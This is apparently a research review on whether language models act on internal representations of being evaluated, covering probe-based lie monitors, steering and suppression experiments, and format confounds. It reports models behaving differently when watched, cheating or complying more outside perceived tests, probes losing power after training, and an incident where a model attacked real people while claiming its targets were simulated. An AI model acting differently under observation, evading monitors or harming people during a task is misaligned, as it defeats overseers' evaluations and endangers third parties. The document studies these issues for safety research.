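A monitor can be useful without proof that the model uses the feature its probe detects, provided researchers have tested the monitor on cases like those it will be used on, at the threshold they will use. It also helps if people review its alarms and check samples of what it passes. But it is hard to know whether future cases will be similar. For example, an instruction to deceive might cause both the lies in the test data and the feature the probe detects. If the model later lies without such an instruction, the feature may be absent, in which case the probe will miss the lie. If the model can't produce the lie without the feature, however, the feature will be present whatever prompted the lie. Evidence that the model uses the feature is therefore a reason to expect the probe to keep working, but not a guarantee, because the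 model may be able to produce the same answer another way.

Training can also break the connection. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe fires, and the probe detects a feature that plays no part in lying, the model can lose that feature and go on lying as before. If it needed the feature to lie, it would at least have to find another way. Training that doesn't target the probe can break the connection too. Jayabahu cites a study in which further training of this kind left probes with an average AUROC of 0.376 outside their own domain. Developers can detect such a change only by testing the probe again on new lies with reliable labels, and they may not have any for a model they have not yet caught lying.

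## Do models act on their representation of being evaluated?

Developers decide whether to release a model partly based on safety tests, which are informative only if the model behaves similarly outside them. Suppose a model sabotages 10% of its real tasks but only 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests. If it recognises every test, the tests will understate the rate of sabotage by a factor of ten.

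Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model and its tests, notes that the model's awareness of evaluation is "not always verbalized". Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

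Anthropic tried to count the tests in which Mythos 5.2's awareness of being evaluated affected its behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 meant that the internal evidence linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

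In 43% of the tests, the judge saw a representation and a choice together. This is only an association, and the model might have made the same choice even if it had not recognised the test. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to look for an effect is to change the prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the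 comparison covers a single task.

Other models behave worse in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations from real use. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. For example, an agent might recognise a test but think that it rewards persistence when it rewards stopping at a warning.

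A prompt that mentions testing can also change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open models harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, as we would expect if models behave better when tested. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. Perhaps both prompts reduced compliance by suggesting that the answer mattered.

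A model can even behave much worse while believing that it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So a model may not act on the belief it states in its reasoning.

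Researchers can also insert or remove sentences about testing in a model's written reasoning. Heidari and colleagues review several such experiments, with conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models take fewer covert actions, but Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that it had little effect on the benchmark behaviour of open models. These experiments measure the effect of the written sentences, so they would miss a representation that changes behaviour without appearing in the text. This seems possible, since Deckenbach and colleagues found that models trained on documents about how evaluations are designed scored better on safety benchmarks without ever mentioning that they recognised a test.

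### How much could the probe have predicted?

Heidari and colleagues looked for the representation itself, using the probe that separated tests from conversations in all six models (AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, against about 0.5 for random directions). To find out whether the probe's score predicts what the models say, they sampled three answers to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. GPT-5.4 rated how strongly each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its answer because of the test).

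In every model, the mutual information between the probe's score and the judge's was below 0.04 nats at all layers. This sounds like strong evidence that the two are unrelated, but the judge's scores hardly vary, so there was little to predict. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. If S is the probe's score and J the judge's, then

I(S;J) = H(J) − H(J|S) ≤ H(J)

For Olmo3-32B, the judge gave 93.90% of answers a 0, 5.97% a 1 and 0.13% a 3. The entropy is therefore

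H(J) = −0.9390 ln 0.9390 − 0.0597 ln 0.0597 − 0.0013 ln 0.0013 ≈ 0.24 nats

Even a perfect predictor of the judge's score would have only 0.24 nats of mutual information with it. The third column below gives this maximum for all six models.

| Model | Answers scored above 0 | Highest possible mutual information (nats) | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 0.24 | 0.41 |
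| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

For Olmo3-32B, a value below 0.04 nats means that the probe accounts for less than 17% of the uncertainty about the judge's score. The same value doesn't show how well the probe predicts the scores for Nemotron3-49B, because even a perfect probe would have stayed below 0.04 nats.

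The rank correlations have a similar ceiling. Heidari and colleagues report that the correlation between the two scores stays below 0.19 in absolute value. A perfect correlation would normally be 1, but if only a fraction p of answers score above 0, and we treat those answers as tied, the correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)). The largest value they found, 0.188 in Qwen3-32B, is almost half of that maximum. It is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.74 for picking out the answers that show some awareness of a test (or 0.26 if the correlation is negative). An AUROC of 0.74 is about as good as the probe's headline result.

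The comparison with random directions is therefore much more informative than the absolute values. The best random direction in Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.134, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.67. In four of the six models, random directions did at least as well as the probe, and in all six they came within about 0.006 nats of the probe's mutual information. Random directions may be predictive because MASK contains six types of prompt. If some types provoke more talk of testing than others, any direction that separates the types will predict some of that talk.

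The ceiling is even lower for a probe that reads the end of the prompt, because it gives all three answers to that prompt the same score and so can't predict which of them will mention a test. Heidari and colleagues also read the activations at the end of each answer, which removes this limit, but the probe again did no better than random directions.

### What the judge counted

Almost all of the scores above 0 are 1s, which mean weak or ambiguous hints. In one example, the model plays a spokesperson for an American football team, and a reporter asks "Are you sure?" The model reasons that the reporter is probably sceptical or "testing my confidence". This thought is about the reporter, not an AI evaluation, so there is no reason to expect a feature that represents AI evaluations to predict it. Explicit awareness, scored 2 or 3, appeared in at most 0.2% of any model's answers, or about 6 in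 3,000.

Heidari and colleagues repeated the analysis with a judge that had looser instructions and scored answers from 0 to 100. It gave 60% of Olmo3-32B's answers a score above 0, which raises the ceiling to at least 0.67 nats. The probe still did no better than random directions. However, the new judge's scores mostly reflected something other than awareness of a test. In a sample of 80 answers that it scored at least 75 and the original judge scored 0, only 4 explicitly mentioned an evaluation. Most of the others discussed the assigned role or the instructions.

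The comparison is also limited because every prompt in it came from a test, while the probe distinguishes tests from conversations. If the feature had the value 2 on every MASK prompt and 1 on every conversation, and it alone determined whether the model talked about testing, its mutual information with that behaviour would still be 0 on the MASK prompts, because the feature would be constant there. To detect the dependence, one would have to measure the same behaviour in ordinary conversations too.

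The weak dependence thus supports only the conclusion that, on prompts like those in MASK, this probe would be a poor monitor for talk of testing. It doesn't show that the models ignore the feature.

### What the steering showed

Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models along the probe's direction. Without steering, the judge's average score was between 0.03 and 0.07. At the most responsive layers, pushing the activations towards the "test" end raised the score by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, and many combinations of layer and strength produced empty answers.

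Like other steering results, this is evidence that the feature can control the model's behavior, but not that the model normally uses it. The result is compatible with the weak dependence because steering may set the feature to values it never has on MASK prompts.

As controls, Heidari and colleagues pushed the model in both directions and recorded when its outputs broke down. Pushing towards the "ordinary use" end changed the scores less, which is evidence against general disruption, since that should have similar effects in both directions. The experiment couldn't show whether this push suppresses talk of testing, because there was almost none to suppress.

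The steering runs had no random-direction control, although Heidari and colleagues used random directions everywhere else. The control matters because steering along a direction that researchers would not have labelled "evaluation" can also raise evaluation awareness. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, with features from a sparse autoencoder. Features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming.

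The experiment would also have come closer to testing whether the model uses the direction if Heidari and colleagues had not rescaled the vector. The vector is an average difference between prompts, so adding it at its original length would have shown what a change of ordinary size does.

Their results from different stages of training are another sign that decoding and control can diverge. In both Olmo models, the probe's direction hardly changed after the first stage of training on example answers, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 between the later versions. The effect of steering did change. It grew from stage to stage in the smaller model. In the larger one, it was strongest before any of this training, fell, and partly recovered at the last stage. (The paper's abstract says that the effect grows at every stage, which is true only of the smaller model.)

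### Steering several layers at once

Nayan and colleagues measured how models behave as well as what they say. They trained probes on 35 open models, using prompts from SAD, a data set of questions about whether a text comes from testing or deployment. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.86. The median position of the most accurate layer was 46% of the way through the network. Probes nearly always distinguished testing from deployment better than the models did when asked, but models with better probe scores were not noticeably better at making the distinction themselves.

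They first steered three models at a single layer. This changed the models' ability to tell test transcripts from real ones by at most 0.017 in AUROC. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, and three kinds of behaviour changed:

- Its AUROC on the transcripts fell by up to 0.123.
- It labelled every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation when they pushed towards "evaluation".
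- The share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points in either direction, depending on the sign of the push.

Matched random vectors reproduced none of these effects. This is better evidence of control than Heidari and colleagues provide, and it covers a behaviour that matters for safety.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that causal influence requires steering at several layers. That would make sense if the layers held redundant copies of the feature, since later layers could make up for a change to one copy. But the three models they steered at a single layer did not include Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the difference in results might come from the model rather than the number of layers. Steering Llama at each of the three layers separately would show whether it does.

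Pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it comply more with harmful requests, while pushing it towards "deployment" made it safer. The opposite should happen if models behave well because they think they are being tested. Telling models that a grader would assess the response, by contrast, lowered average compliance. One explanation is that the direction represents something like "this isn't real". Telling models that a situation was hypothetical raised compliance in several of them, by as much as 30 points in one. A direction can therefore separate tests from deployment and change how a model acts without representing the idea that someone is assessing the model.

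According to Nayan and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) had earlier steered QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that mentioned being tested in 17.8% of its answers. Steering raised this rate to 58.0% in one direction and lowered it to 0.8% in the other. Because the starting rate was well above zero, this experiment could show that steering suppresses such mentions, which Heidari and colleagues' experiment could not. Abdelnabi and Salem also found changes in safety-related behaviour, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the size and direction of these changes differed between models.

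### Suppressing the representation

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing its representation of being tested should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Mythos Preview and describes the experiment in the model's system card. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, suppression made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had only a limited effect on deception and power-seeking. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose more than it had in earlier models.

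These experiments come closest to the question developers care about, because they measure behavior in the models that people use. If a model cooperates more with misuse under suppression, that suggests the tests made it look somewhat safer than it is. But the increase needs to be compared with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because almost any disturbance may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, much as random directions interrupted some of the fabrications in Luikham's experiments. Only the part of the increase that exceeds the effect of the random vectors is specific to evaluation awareness.

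Researchers could also test harmful requests from ordinary use, and set the feature to its typical value in ordinary conversations instead of subtracting a fixed vector. On test prompts, this should remove whatever the model does because it recognises the test, but it should change very little on the ordinary requests, where the feature is already close to that value. If compliance rose equally on both, the edit would have weakened refusal in general.

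Researchers can check whether suppression works by using a model whose response to tests they already know. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering this model towards deployment made it add fewer type hints. The link between recognising a test and acting on it certainly exists in this model, because researchers trained it in. The result therefore shows that steering can interrupt such a link, but not that other models have one.

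A deliberate marker like this also raises the ceiling on mutual information. If the model adds type hints in half of its answers, the marker's entropy is 0.69 nats, nearly three times the highest value in Heidari and colleagues' experiment. The marker labels each answer separately and doesn't require the model to mention testing.

### Evaluation or format?

Tests for language models often have numbered options, complete instructions and tidy wording, whereas ordinary requests are often short and informal. A probe that detects only this format could appear to detect evaluation. We can separate the effects of format and evaluation with four kinds of prompt.

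| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | An evaluator's multiple-choice question | A real user's request laid out in the same way |
| **Casual format** | A test written as a chat message | A real user's chat message |

In most data sets, the prompts that come from evaluations are also the ones formatted like evaluations, so a feature for evaluation and a feature for format have the same values. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* used prompts whose format doesn't match their context to show that a standard probe mostly followed format. But it also found, as Nayan and colleagues report, that a probe trained on prompts in which format and context vary separately can recover a real signal about the context.

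When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify all four kinds, the best had an AUROC of only 0.622. Gemma2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly classified more than 90% of benchmark-formatted tests, but they also classified almost all benchmark-formatted requests from ordinary use as tests.

They argue that the internal representation depends less on format than the models' answers do. They rewrote the SAD prompts in several ways and applied a probe trained on the original versions. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the accuracy of Gemma2-9B-Instruct's own answers fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. This shows that the probe doesn't depend on exact wording. But the rewritten prompts kept their subjects, and test questions may be about different subjects from users' requests, so the probe could be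 detecting the topic. In a preliminary sparse autoencoder analysis of the much smaller Gemma-3-1B, most of the features that differed strongly between tests and ordinary prompts responded to formatting, which suggests that format may still matter.

Heidari and colleagues built their direction from pairs of prompts with the same style and content. This makes it unlikely that the direction represents format alone, but it may still not represent the same thing on real benchmarks. When they averaged the probe's scores over all tokens in Nemotron3-49B, its AUROC for separating MASK prompts from real conversations was about 0.3 in the middle and later layers, so it usually ranked the MASK prompts as more like ordinary use. A threshold set on two other benchmarks, one of mathematics problems and one of common misconceptions, also gave worse than chance accuracy on MASK, so the sign of the difference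 depends on the benchmark. If the direction represented being evaluated, the sign should not change between evaluations.

Some ways of reporting results hide such reversals. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) plots the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so 0.3 counts as much as 0.7. This is reasonable for testing whether a layer contains any information that separates the prompts, but a claim about what the direction means also requires the sign. The paper's main claim, that larger models respond more to context and less to format, would help explain why studies of small and large models disagree.

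An experiment that combined the four kinds of prompt with activation patching could test both what the feature represents and whether the model uses it. It would need a behaviour that differs between tests and ordinary use even when the format is the same, such as how often the model lies. Researchers would start with an evaluator's multiple-choice question and replace the feature's value with its value on a real user's multiple-choice question. If the feature represents evaluation and the model uses it, the model should lie about as often as it does with real users. If the feature represents format, its value is the same on both prompts, so the replacement should not change how often the model lies.

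They would then repeat the patch with a value from a casually worded test, which reverses the predictions. A feature for evaluation has the same value on both prompts, so the patch should not change behaviour, whereas a feature for format has a different value, so the patch could change behaviour if the model uses that feature. They would also run the usual controls with random directions, and if neither patch had an effect, they would next patch several layers together.

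The prompts should also vary in what the test appears to measure. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, agents changed their behaviour when they learned the objective of an evaluation, but not when they learned only that they were being evaluated. A direction built by contrasting "AI evaluator" with "real user" may therefore miss the representation the models act on.
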